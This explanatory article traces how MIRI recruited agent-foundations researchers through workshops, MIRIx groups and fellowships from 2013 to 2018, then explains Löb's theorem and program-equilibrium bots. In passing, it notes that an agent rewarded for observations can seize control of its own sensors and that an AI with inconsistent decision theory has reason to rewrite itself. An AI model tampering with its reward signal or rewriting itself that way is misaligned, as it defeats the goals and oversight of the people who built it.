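# MIRI's research workshops, MIRIx groups and summer fellowships as a way into agent foundations

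## What is agent foundations, and why did MIRI have to recruit for it?

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on how an idealised agent should reason, decide and trust its successors. Researchers study it as groundwork for aligning advanced AI, which means making sure that systems more capable than people reliably pursue goals that are good for people. Much of the field developed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. From 2013, MIRI used research workshops, locally run groups called MIRIx and summer fellows programs to look for people to work on agent foundations.

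MIRI began in 2000 and was called the Singularity Institute until early 2013. For its first four years its only member was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about how to make smarter-than-human machines safe. By 2006 most of its effort went into public outreach, including an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and later the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning. In February 2009 he used his essays as the first material for LessWrong, a web forum where much of the early work on agent foundations appeared. Its readers became the core of what is now called the rationalist community, a loose network of people interested in probability, cognitive bias and the long-run risks of AI. MIRI also taught reasoning techniques, but by April 2013 it had handed that work to a separate nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which later ran the summer programs with MIRI.

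### The problems

MIRI was working on agent foundations before it used that name. In 2013 it called the work Friendly AI research, where a "Friendly AI" is one that improves itself stably and has humane values. In December 2014, MIRI researchers Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote up the technical agenda under the title "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". According to a later note on MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI added "Agent Foundations" to the title in July 2016 to distinguish the agenda from a second one on machine learning.

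Soares and Fallenstein (2014) draw an analogy with chess in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that shows what "foundations" means here. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution, a search through the tree of all possible continuations. Nobody can build the full tree, but without the idea of it a programmer would struggle to explain why any practical shortcut should work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a comparable description of the problem that a generally intelligent agent solves, and they named four topics where they thought work could start immediately.

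One topic is the agent's place in its own world. In Ray Solomonoff's 1964 model of induction, a learner receives one bit at a time from its environment and predicts the next, with no other interaction between them. A real system runs on hardware inside the world it is trying to model. Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2002 case in which a search algorithm was supposed to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The algorithm turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found that solution in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. A theory of embedded agents would have to specify which possible worlds contain a given algorithm, how much more weight the simpler ones deserve, and how to score the agent's performance. Scoring is also difficult because an agent rewarded for what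 it observes can do very well by seizing control of its own sensors.

The field's best-known puzzle, Newcomb's problem, comes from decision theory, the study of idealised procedures for choosing. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a theory that MIRI developed later, uses a version with two transparent boxes. You see $1,000 in the left box and $1 million in the right one, and you may take both or only the right. A demon who is good at predicting people put the million there only if she expected you to leave the left box alone. Causal decision theory, which compares the effects of each act, recommends taking both boxes, because the money is already there. But the demon can foresee this reasoning, so people who follow it tend to find the right box empty. The puzzle matters more for software than for people, because others can copy a program, read its code and work out what it will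 do.

Logical uncertainty is the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Suppose a program must bet on whether a distant digit of pi is a 7, without time to calculate it. One in ten seems a reasonable probability. Standard probability theory does not allow this answer, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from what it knows, and the digit follows from the definition of pi. Real reasoners have limited time, so they need rules for guessing about logic as well as about the world.

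The remaining topic, which Soares and Fallenstein call Vingean reflection, is reasoning about agents more intelligent than oneself. A programmer who writes a chess program stronger than she is cannot predict its moves, or she would play as well as it does, but she may still have good reason to expect it to win. An AI system that designs its own successor needs the same kind of reason to trust it. An agent that acts only on what it can prove runs into a difficulty known as the Löbian obstacle. To give its successor blanket trust, the agent would have to prove that anything the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove, so the agent cannot give blanket trust to a successor that uses the same system.

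Soares and Fallenstein chose these topics because they wanted problems that were tractable, specific to alignment, unsafe to leave to future AI systems, and "uncrowded", meaning that few people worked on them. They considered program verification crucial but left it out, mainly because a lively community was already working on it. Choosing neglected problems also makes it hard to find people trained to solve them.

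### The field before 2013

Before 2013 the work was mostly Yudkowsky's. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, lists it in the research part of *2013 in Review*. Yudkowsky wrote "Creating Friendly AI" (2001) and "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004), neither of them technical. Around 2005 he arrived at timeless decision theory, though he wrote little of it down until 2009 and 2010. He also worked on the theory of self-improving agents during parts of 2003 to 2009, some of that time with Marcello Herreshoff, and the two returned to the Löbian obstacle in the summer of 2009. Peter de Blanc and Daniel Dewey added three papers that Muehlhauser described as "somewhat technical".

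Others entered the field through the forum. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (August 2009) set out what people now call updateless decision theory. Dai wrote that he had combined ideas from the forum with some of his own because Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish his theory soon. One of Dai's examples was a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov had posted that March. An agent holding $100 meets a predictor that tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks for the $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads.

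If the predictor is reliable, an agent built to pay ends up with an average of $5,050 (nothing on heads, $10,100 on tails), while an agent built to refuse always keeps its $100. Once the coin has come up heads, though, paying seems to be a pure loss. Wei Dai's agent pays anyway, because it looks for the response that does best across all the worlds it cares about, including those its observations rule out. The wiki page *Updateless Decision Theory* says that agents following either of the two standard theories refuse to pay when asked, although they would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. An AI system with that inconsistency has a reason to rewrite itself, which is how the puzzle came to look like a safety problem. Wei Dai's proposal was incomplete, as he acknowledged. He used a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to judge the logical consequences of the agent's choices, and called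 logical uncertainty an open problem.

MIRI held a decision theory workshop in March 2010. Yudkowsky, Wei Dai, Stuart Armstrong, Anna Salamon and Gary Drescher attended, and about a dozen others joined some of the discussions. Drescher had written a book touching on the same questions. The workshop led to a private mailing list, which Muehlhauser credited with much of the later progress on timeless and updateless decision theories. He added that most of that progress came from people outside MIRI: Wei Dai, Armstrong, Nesov and Vladimir Slepnev.

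The list was small, and LessWrong had readers interested in its work but rather few who could add to it. In April 2010, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*, Drescher sent the list a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The agent simulates the predictor, treats the prediction as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this, so the powerful agent gets less than a simpler one might. A year later, Slepnev (2011) posted the puzzle to LessWrong in *Example decision theory problem* and asked whether the forum could help or whether the list should "keep working as a small clique". One person replied that the clique was "barely active and can go for weeks or a month between email". Another admired Slepnev's posts and had stayed on the site because of them, but could not extend the mathematics and had never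 commented on one before.

### The turn to research

MIRI started to withdraw from outreach in the middle of 2012, before it had any success with workshops. The outreach part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* traces the decision to an offer from Singularity University to acquire the Singularity Summit, a sale that closed in December 2012. In November 2012, MIRI experimented with putting four researchers together for a week, and they produced a new probabilistic logic. This result suggested workshops as an alternative to outreach.

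In April 2013, after three months of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders, MIRI announced a new strategy (MIRI 2013). It would spend less on outreach because it doubted the value of doing more. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had recently stepped up its own outreach, a group at Cambridge was starting to do the same, and both had the prestige of their universities. MIRI's research would shift towards the mathematics of Friendly AI. MIRI considered good work on strategy (how AI might develop, and which interventions would help) hard to buy, because few people knew enough to contribute and most of the existing analysis had not been written up clearly. It saw a similar problem with philosophical work on Friendly AI. Outsiders could engage with the mathematics more easily. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers read and commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting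 it on its blog.

Workshops suited an organisation short of money and unsure of its methods. MIRI expected most of the later ones that year to have four to eight participants and to cost about $5,000 each. It could vary the format and the people, see who did well, and put off hiring until it knew more. It wanted the workshops, together with written descriptions of open problems, to help with recruitment, both by identifying researchers it should hire full time and by exposing more researchers to the agenda. It also wanted them to produce concrete progress on the problems.

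### Why ordinary recruitment would not do

A research institute normally hires people who have trained at universities and whose work has been vetted by journals. Friendly AI research had no department, journal or degree. Muehlhauser described MIRI's task as creating a new field as well as a new institute. In March 2013 MIRI put up a page of recommended courses for would-be researchers, which served partly as a syllabus. The field has remained hard to classify. The subtitle of *Agent foundations* (2025), a post by Alex Altair, who had worked at MIRI in 2013, describes it as "not really math, not really science".

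MIRI finished 2013 with five full-time staff. Four worked on operations, and Yudkowsky was the only researcher. MIRI later wrote that at the start of 2014 it had several open problems and "very few people available to do the work".

People disagreed about whether academics could have done the work. On 27 October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed MIRI's strategy with three sceptical acquaintances: Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which the funder Open Philanthropy later grew; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. According to MIRI's published summary of the disagreements (MIRI, 2014), Steinhardt and Amodei thought a description in plain English was enough, since academics know how to formalise a problem once they understand it. Yudkowsky thought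 people who could do that were too rare to rely on, and that MIRI had to get a problem 50% or 80% solved before it could hand it to outside researchers. Karnofsky thought academics mainly lacked a willingness to choose their topics by importance, and that if MIRI could get them to work on Friendly AI anyway, it would have many good researchers.

Muehlhauser's review gives some support to each side. He could find earlier, related academic work for every open problem Yudkowsky had described, so the subject was less foreign to universities than it looked. But when he talked to the top researchers MIRI hoped to work with, perhaps their most common complaint was that the material was not formal or clear enough to be worth their effort. That is roughly what we would expect if Yudkowsky were right, though it may equally reflect how MIRI wrote.

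At the same meeting, Muehlhauser said he also preferred technical work because technical problems seemed to attract "higher-g thinkers" more easily than strategy research did (transcript in MIRI, 2014); *g* is psychologists' term for general intelligence. He wanted such people to think about strategy too, and he was already drawing workshop participants into a reading group on the draft of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He presented this as part of his own case, distinct from Yudkowsky's simpler one that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so MIRI should. Steinhardt called the point about intelligence oversimplified, saying that people have different skills and that he was not sure mathematicians had the best ones for this job. Muehlhauser offered his claim as an impression, and the Gowers episode is weak evidence for it, since reading a draft and leaving a comment involves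 much less commitment than joining a field.

There was also a tension in what MIRI wanted from mathematicians. In April 2013, it saw an advantage in their willingness to work on a crisply stated problem whether or not they thought it socially important. By the end of the year, Muehlhauser was instead stressing that people who treated the problems as material for a mathematics journal could work all day close to what MIRI cared about and produce nothing useful to it. He wrote that by far the most novel progress had come from people who were thinking about Friendly AI. An interesting problem might be enough to bring a mathematician to Berkeley for a week, but MIRI also needed some of them to adopt its reasons for wanting the problem solved.

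## How did the research workshops choose people, and whom did they bring in?

After a four-person experiment in November 2012, MIRI ran five research workshops in 2013, one in 2014 and six in 2015. The six researchers it hired in 2014 and 2015 had all attended a workshop before they started work, though MIRI also knew several of them through other channels. The way MIRI chose workshop participants changed from year to year.

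### The five workshops of 2013

MIRI held its first workshop of 2013 in Berkeley from 3 to 24 April. It wanted to attack as many open problems as it could with as many researchers as it could gather, to learn quickly which problems were tractable and who was likely to contribute later. MIRI announced the twelve participants in March without asking for applications. Four had attended the November workshop: Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, who both worked at Google. The other eight were Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey from Oxford, Jacob Steinhardt and Jessica Taylor from Stanford, Andrew Critch and Qiaochu Yuan from Berkeley, Patrick LaVictoire from the University of Wisconsin, and Benya Fallenstein (Benja in MIRI's older documents) from the University of Vienna. MIRI's archive of workshop dates and rosters, *Research Workshops*, lists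 the same twelve people, although a faulty copy gives the July roster for April.

The eight newcomers were supposed to leave after nine days while the original four carried on alone, but people came and went, and five stayed for the full three weeks. MIRI thought the experiment successful enough to repeat, but the remaining workshops that year lasted a week each and covered narrower topics.

Eight people met in Berkeley from 8 to 14 July to work on logical uncertainty and the Löbian obstacle. Abram Demski of the University of Southern California was one of three newcomers, and the topics included his earlier work on probabilities for logical statements. Muehlhauser judged that this workshop made less progress per day than April's. A workshop on decision theory followed in Berkeley from 7 to 13 September, with eleven participants. It brought in Wei Dai, Gary Drescher and Vladimir Slepnev from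 the decision theory mailing list, and academics such as Kenny Easwaran of the University of Southern California.

In November MIRI held its only workshop of the year outside Berkeley. The Future of Humanity Institute hosted eleven participants in Oxford from the 23rd to the 29th. The location drew researchers based in Europe, including Ramana Kumar from Cambridge, Jan Leike from Freiburg, and Catrin Campbell-Moore and Gregory Wheeler from Munich. They worked on probabilistic logic and on agents that reason about themselves. Thirteen people, including the mathematical physicist John Baez, worked on much the same topics in Berkeley from 14 to 20 December. That workshop produced seven short technical reports, and MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) notes that several of them built on results from the July and November workshops.

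Each workshop began with a day or two of tutorials on its open problems. According to MIRI, about 35 researchers who were not very familiar with the material attended the tutorials, including some of the seven visitors who came only for the first day. Yudkowsky, Christiano and Fallenstein already knew the material well. When MIRI asked first-time participants how happy they were to have come, the median answer was 8.5 out of 10.

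The five rosters list 35 different people filling 55 places. Yudkowsky went to all five workshops, Fallenstein to four, Christiano to three, eleven others to two and the remaining 21 to one. So even in the year when MIRI was looking hardest for new people, it gave many of its places to people it had already tried out, and a newcomer would usually have met several participants who had worked together before.

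According to statistics MIRI published, 15 of the 35 had a PhD: nine in mathematics, four in computer science, one in cognitive science and one in philosophy and computer science jointly. Three were women, by MIRI's count at the time, and three were assistant professors or higher. Almost all were under 30 and had published little. Muehlhauser concluded that MIRI needed more experienced participants, who would be more likely to know related results and formal tools, have productive research habits and be able to write for peer review. The format may have helped make such people harder to recruit, since a graduate student can usually spare a week for an unfamiliar subject more easily than a professor can.

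### What the application figures show

MIRI put an application form for future workshops online in June 2013, too late for the April workshop. Its announcements of the July, September and December workshops all invited anyone with a strong mathematics background to apply. The September announcement was posted two months ahead (MIRI, 2013). All three posts also encouraged people who could not make the dates to apply, because MIRI would tell them about later workshops long before announcing them publicly.

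By the end of 2013 MIRI had received 227 applications, not counting spam and applicants it considered clearly incapable of mathematical research. It had so far judged 60 people promising and was still processing 47 applications. Of the 60, 23 attended a workshop that year, and MIRI had had little or no earlier contact with about half of those 23.

| Step | People | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious applications, June to December 2013 | 227 | |
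| Processed by the end of the year | 180 | 79% of applications |
| Judged promising | 60 | 33% of those processed |
| Attended a workshop in 2013 | 23 | 38% of the promising, 13% of those processed |
| Attended, with little or no earlier contact | 11 or 12 | about 6% of those processed |

MIRI did not say how many of the other 37 promising applicants it turned away, so the 38% cannot be read as an acceptance rate. Some may have been waiting for a suitable date or topic, since the form also served as a mailing list, and others may have declined. The 33% is closer to a measure of selection, but it reflects MIRI's own opinion of a pool from which it had already removed the weakest applicants, and MIRI did not publish its criteria. Nobody followed up the 120 or so applicants who did not make the list, so we cannot tell whether MIRI judged talent well or was only strict.

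About half of the 23 already knew MIRI, and some of them may have filled in the form after an informal invitation or after attending in April. The final rosters for July, September and December match the announced ones exactly, so either MIRI kept updating its posts as people confirmed, or nobody who answered one of these late calls got into the workshop it advertised.

The figures are more useful as a measure of reach. In about seven months, a small nonprofit with an unusual research subject got about a dozen researchers it barely knew, roughly enough to fill one workshop, to spend up to a week on its problems. Muehlhauser wrote that the workshops had exposed many new researchers to the agenda, but that this had led to less independent work than he had hoped.

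### From the course list to a job

People without the right training could prepare for a workshop with MIRI's list of recommended courses. The list began as a LessWrong post, *Course recommendations for Friendliness*, by Louie Helm, MIRI's deputy director. Helm wrote that he had first thought Friendly AI was a programming problem, then found it was "mostly a math problem". His list included cognitive science, the psychology of bias, set theory, mathematical logic, numerical analysis and quantum computing. He asked readers who had studied most of the subjects to get in touch, because MIRI rarely heard from such people.

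Some readers questioned the list. One with a degree in computer science thought a cursory knowledge of most of the computing topics was enough at that stage of the research, and another wanted it to include game theory and the study of how groups make choices. The version on MIRI's website drew more visitors in 2013 than the donations page, but only about a dozen people wrote to MIRI about it. MIRI named one person who had attended a workshop because of it, Nate Soares.

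Soares was 24, had degrees in computer science and economics, and worked for Google in Seattle as a software engineer. At school he was two years ahead of his class in mathematics and won regional competitions, but he chose not to pursue the subject. In *The mechanics of my recent productivity*, which he posted in January 2014, he says he read Yudkowsky's Sequences about a year earlier. In August 2013 he started donating to MIRI and studying.

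He studied from 11 August to 12 December while keeping his job. On weekdays he usually studied for an hour and a half before work, half an hour at lunch and three to four hours in the evening. On weekend days he studied on and off for 8 to 12 hours. He slowed down in November, when he was also writing a novel. He estimated that he studied for slightly less than 500 hours in total. He finished five textbooks and read half of two more, doing the exercises he didn't find tedious and asking for help on an online mathematics question-and-answer site when he couldn't solve one.

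The first two textbooks covered cognitive science and the psychology of bias, the first subjects on Helm's list. Soares later decided that they had not been particularly relevant to MIRI's research. The other five were on category theory, set theory, model theory, computability and logic, and the logic of provability. He reviewed each book for LessWrong while starting the next, and he also summarised two of MIRI's papers. The writing helped him understand the material and let people at MIRI watch him learn. He acknowledged that part of his success came from having "successfully signaled my competence and my drive to the right people".

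MIRI invited Soares to the first two days of the December workshop, with the option of staying longer if things went well. He had worried that he would not know enough to be useful. He stayed, helped Fallenstein find one of the workshop's results, on agents that build successors like themselves, and wrote one of the seven technical reports. About three weeks later MIRI asked him to become a research associate. A comment under the LessWrong version of Soares's post says this meant an unpaid collaborator, and the commenter expected MIRI's future hires to spend some time as associates first. Soares planned to keep his job at Google, but by 1 April 2014 he was working full time for MIRI, and on 1 June 2015 he became its executive director.

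Soares's story shows that a capable programmer could reach the frontier of this field in four months of evenings and weekends, which would hardly be possible in an older branch of mathematics. But he called it "a single datum", and he was unusually well prepared. He had a strong grounding in the theory of computing and had already read some material on Gödel and type theory. It is unknown how many others tried the same course and gave up.

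In 2014 MIRI replaced its list of courses with Soares's *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, which requires much less study. The guide recommends learning some set theory, computability, logic and probability theory, then choosing one topic from MIRI's agenda and studying it in depth. It also advises readers to skip what they already know and put aside any textbook they dislike. A commenter on *MIRI research guide*, the LessWrong post about it, noticed that much of the computer science was gone and that there was no longer a book on AI. Later versions of the guide include sections on AI and machine learning.

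According to the guide, researchers generally joined MIRI either by attending a workshop and getting to know the staff in person, or by making progress on the agenda by themselves and sending in the results. Soares warned that workshops had few places and that there was often a long wait between them.

### Veterans in 2014, newcomers in 2015

The wait was longest after December 2013. MIRI held only one research workshop in 2014 because, according to its *2014 review* (2015), the staff researchers needed time to write up existing results and MIRI wanted to concentrate on recruitment. Holding fewer workshops could help recruitment because a week-long workshop took up the time of the few people who could do the research, and newcomers got little out of it without something to read first. MIRI instead put its effort into the research agenda, the guide and the MIRIx groups, which could introduce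 people to the problems without a trip to Berkeley.

MIRI held one workshop in 2014, from 3 to 11 May, and invited only people who had attended one before. As MIRI (2014) had announced in February, the nine participants worked on decision theory and on "tiling agents", meaning agents that can justify building successors much like themselves. The participants were Yudkowsky, Bárász, Christiano, Fallenstein, Herreshoff, LaVictoire, Soares, Yuan and Nisan Stiennon of Stanford. MIRI also hosted researchers in Berkeley for a few days or weeks at a time. Eight came in 2014, including Demski, Slepnev and Scott Garrabrant, a doctoral student in mathematics at UCLA who had not yet been to a workshop.

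Muehlhauser was disappointed with the growth of the research programme that year, and blamed a lack of staff to start new recruitment efforts. For 2015 MIRI hired a contractor, Jesse Galef, to help organise a summer workshop series. MIRI invited many of the most promising people who had applied for earlier workshops or done well in MIRIx groups. By March, before it had sent all the invitations, about 25 people had confirmed that they were interested and available. According to MIRI's *An Astounding Year*, the series and that summer's fellows program were meant to loosen MIRI's "talent bottleneck" by finding more people who could do its style of research.

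The six introductory workshops took place in Berkeley between 4 May and 30 August 2015. Each lasted three days and covered one topic from the agenda. Three were on decision theory, two on logical uncertainty and one on Vingean reflection. Participants discussed the open problems, started projects together and often wrote them up afterwards on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a website MIRI had launched that year. Four MIRI researchers, Fallenstein, LaVictoire, Soares and Yudkowsky, attended all six.

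The rosters name 40 other people, each of whom came once. Only five of them had attended a workshop in 2013, so MIRI met 35 new participants in eighteen days of workshops, as many people as had attended in all of 2013. Some came from philosophy or computer science departments, and others from companies such as Google, Twitter and Ericsson, from the Perimeter Institute for theoretical physics or from the Israel Defense Forces. In three days MIRI could see whether someone followed the material and had ideas, but it had far less chance than at the longer April 2013 workshop to see how they did once the first ideas ran out.

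### The six researchers MIRI hired

The table lists everyone who joined MIRI as a full-time researcher in 2014 and 2015. Their first workshops are taken from the archive, and most of their backgrounds from MIRI's *Final fundraiser day announcing our new team* (2015).

| Researcher | First workshop | Background | Joined full time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benya Fallenstein | April 2013 | University of Vienna, then Bristol | April 2014 | 12 months |
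| Nate Soares | December 2013 | Degrees in computer science and economics; software engineer at Google | April 2014 | under 4 months |
| Patrick LaVictoire | April 2013 | PhD in mathematics, UC Berkeley; machine learning at the company Quixey | March 2015 | 23 months |
| Jessica Taylor | April 2013 | Master's in computer science, Stanford | August 2015 | 28 months |
| Andrew Critch | April 2013 | PhD in mathematics, UC Berkeley; co-founder of CFAR; trader at Jane Street | September 2015 | 29 months |
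| Scott Garrabrant | May 2015 | Doctoral student in mathematics, UCLA | December 2015 | 7 months |

MIRI's documents differ slightly on when Fallenstein joined, with one giving March 2014, but all six clearly attended a research workshop before their appointments. Four of them started with the April workshop, for which MIRI picked the participants before it had an application form, so the 227 applications had little to do with most of these appointments.

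MIRI eventually hired four of the eleven people who joined Yudkowsky at the April 2013 workshop. That is a remarkably high share for one event, but it partly reflects whom MIRI invited. LaVictoire and Fallenstein brought work of their own, which the other participants extended. Critch had co-founded CFAR, MIRI's offshoot. For people like these, the workshop served as a long and unusually informative interview. MIRI gave much the same account when it announced its first two hires in March 2014. It noted that Fallenstein had attended four workshops and contributed to several results, and that Soares had used the December workshop to show what he could do, "including writing".

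The long gaps for LaVictoire, Taylor and Critch suggest that finding people was only part of the problem. In early 2015 Muehlhauser already knew several researchers whom MIRI might hire within a year or two. That summer MIRI could afford one more researcher, possibly two, and still keep a year's expenses in reserve. It then raised $629,123 in its largest fundraiser to date, as MIRI (2015) reported in its September newsletter, and announced further appointments. By then Taylor had been working with MIRI in her spare time for many months.

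Of the six, only Garrabrant came through the 2015 series. He attended its first workshop, but he had already visited MIRI the year before. MIRI (2015) announced his arrival in its December newsletter. MIRI's explanations of how it came to hire him vary. In August it praised him as one of the most impressive attendees of the summer fellows program and mentioned his steady output on the forum. In its September newsletter it credited the fundraiser and the summer workshops. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) said that the workshops and the fellows program together had "directly resulted" in job offers to Garrabrant and Bárász. He had so many contacts with MIRI in so short a time that it is impossible to separate the effect of the three-day workshop in May from that of the others.

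Bárász had been one of the four participants in November 2012, but he is on none of the 2015 workshop rosters. If that summer's events led to his offer, as claimed, it was presumably through the fellows program. He accepted the offer, postponed his start from late 2015 to 2016, and had still not joined when MIRI published its review in July 2016.

MIRI also kept people without hiring them. In 2015 it turned research associates into paid, part-time collaborators at other institutions. The review names seven who made significant contributions that year. Five had been to a research workshop by then: Armstrong, Demski, Garrabrant, Kumar and Vanessa Kosoy, who had come to the first workshop on logical uncertainty. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Kaj Sotala had not, although Benson-Tilsen had visited in 2014.

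By the end of 2015 MIRI had hired five of the 34 people other than Yudkowsky who attended in 2013, and one of the 40 outsiders who attended in 2015. This comparison is unfair to the later group, which had had only a few months to be hired. Demski accepted a full-time post in August 2016, and Sam Eisenstat, who had first come to the same workshop as Garrabrant, appears under MIRI's name on a roster from November 2017. Even so, the shorter and more open workshops do not seem to have been better at producing staff than the long one in April 2013, for which MIRI invited the people it thought most likely to be useful.

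### The later workshops

The archive lists fourteen more events from 2016 to 2018, ten of them in 2016. In April 2016 eight people spent three days on self-reference in type theory and automated theorem provers, to study systems that can model themselves. The Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI followed, over several weeks in May and June. MIRI's *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016) describes talks from Wednesday to Friday and practical workshops at weekends. Anyone could apply to attend any part or propose a talk. The advertised speakers included Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, Bart Selman of Cornell and Tom Dietterich, president of the main American association for AI research. MIRI was thus now getting the experienced academics whom Muehlhauser had missed in 2013.

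The series had four workshops, on transparency, robustness, preference specification, and interactions between agents. MIRI's archive lists 20, 14, 20 and 20 attendees, respectively. Only the workshop on interactions between agents was close to agent foundations, and MIRI's own research was broadening at the same time. In its August newsletter, MIRI (2016) said that half of the research team would move to a new machine learning agenda while the other half continued with agent foundations.

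Between August 2016 and April 2017, MIRI held four weekend workshops on machine learning and AI safety, with 11, 8, 10 and 17 participants. Participants looked for problems about advanced AI that researchers could already model in existing systems. Topics included how to design a cost function that discourages side effects and how to stop a system from pushing a goal to extremes. Some participants had careers in machine learning rather than logic, such as Victoria Krakovna, then at Harvard, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of UC Berkeley, Ethan Perez and Dan Hendrycks. A grant from the *Artificial Intelligence Journal* paid for part of the last workshop. MIRI also had $250,000 over three years from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds AI safety research, and MIRI's *July 2015 Newsletter* (2015) says that some of this would pay for three workshops.

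The new agenda weakened the link between attending a workshop and getting a job. In August 2016 MIRI (2016) announced that Ryan Carey, a data scientist, was joining the machine learning team. He first appears by name on a workshop roster that October, when he was already on staff. He may have attended one of the colloquium workshops earlier, but the archive lists only institutions for those.

Agent foundations still had two workshops in 2016, both mainly for people who had attended before. Nine veterans worked on decision theory for three days in August, and thirteen people, most of them veterans, met in November. MIRI tried again to reach outsiders on 25 and 26 March 2017, with a weekend event for people with technical backgrounds who had not worked extensively with MIRI. Eleven people took part, two of them MIRI staff. This was the last event in the archive that MIRI designed to introduce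 newcomers to agent foundations.

The two remaining workshops brought together people who were already in AI safety. In November 2017, ten researchers, most of whom had attended earlier workshops, compared MIRI's agenda with the research of Christiano, who had moved to OpenAI. In July 2018, interns from MIRI met interns from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's group at Berkeley, for a weekend on the field's concepts and open problems. The following March, MIRI added a note to Soares's guide advising people with a background in computer science or software engineering to apply for the new workshops on AI risk and for engineering jobs at MIRI. Neither the workshops nor the jobs required any familiarity with MIRI's research.

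## What mathematics did workshop participants do?

Participants in the early workshops worked mostly on mathematical logic, applied to idealised programs that reason about themselves and each other. According to MIRI, three lines of work advanced the most in April 2013: Patrick LaVictoire's on cooperation between programs that can read each other's code, Benya Fallenstein's on an agent's trust in successors that reason as it does, and Paul Christiano's on the probabilities a system gives to statements about its own probabilities. All three start from limits on what a formal system can prove or define about itself.

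### Löb's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving sentences from them. The standard one for whole numbers is Peano Arithmetic, or PA. A proof is a finite string of symbols, so logicians can encode it as a number, which lets PA contain sentences about what PA proves. They write □φ for the arithmetical sentence "there is a proof of φ in PA", and PA ⊢ φ to assert, from outside the system, that such a proof exists.

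Anyone who trusts PA believes that whatever it proves is true. It would be convenient if PA could prove this about itself, as □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ") for every sentence φ. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that it cannot:

If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

In words, PA can prove "if this is provable, then it is true" only for sentences it already proves. The same holds for stronger systems that include PA. If φ is a contradiction, the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a system that proves its own consistency must be inconsistent.

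### Two programs that cooperate

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but a player gains by defecting whatever the other does. Standard game theory therefore predicts that both will defect.

The prediction can fail if the players are programs that read each other's source code before they choose. In the 1980s J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against every other program. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call this program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) and object that its cooperation is brittle, because two CliqueBots whose programmers wrote the same idea differently would defect against each other. Simulating the opponent does not help either, because two programs that simulate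 each other never finish.

FairBot instead cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as PA proves only true things, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. The outcome when two FairBots meet is much less clear, because each one's choice depends on a proof about the other, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection look consistent.

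Suppose two people have each written a FairBot independently. Let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the sentence "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". The argument then takes five lines.

1. PA ⊢ □A → B, and PA ⊢ □B → A. This follows from the code. If there is a proof that FairBot 1 cooperates, FairBot 2 finds it and cooperates, and the same is true the other way round.
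2. PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). This combines the two halves of line 1 (∧ means "and").
3. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). Anyone who has a proof that both cooperate can extract a proof about each.
4. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. PA ⊢ A ∧ B. Line 4 has the form □φ → φ, where φ is "both cooperate", so Löb's theorem gives φ.

PA therefore proves that both programs cooperate, so both proof searches succeed and both programs do cooperate. They cooperate rather than defect because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate. Two programs that defected exactly when they could prove that the other would defect would both defect, by the same five-line argument.

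Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result in an unpublished draft, and participants in the April workshop built a general theory around it. MIRI's review credits the framework to LaVictoire and cites the paper under his name, although the January 2014 version lists its six authors alphabetically. A version with a different author order appeared at an AAAI-14 conference workshop, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022).

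FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gives up the points it could gain by defecting. Barasz and colleagues compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that could mutate into something worse but almost certainly won't, though nobody feels obliged to spread the virus in return. Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it finds a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and a proof in a stronger system that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects.

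The stronger system is PA with an added axiom that PA is consistent, which PrudentBot needs to recognise FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but PA cannot prove that no such proof exists, because it cannot prove its own consistency. With the extra axiom, PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot. It has to check how its opponent treats a third party, because no program in the class the paper studies can both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot if it checks only how its opponent treats it.

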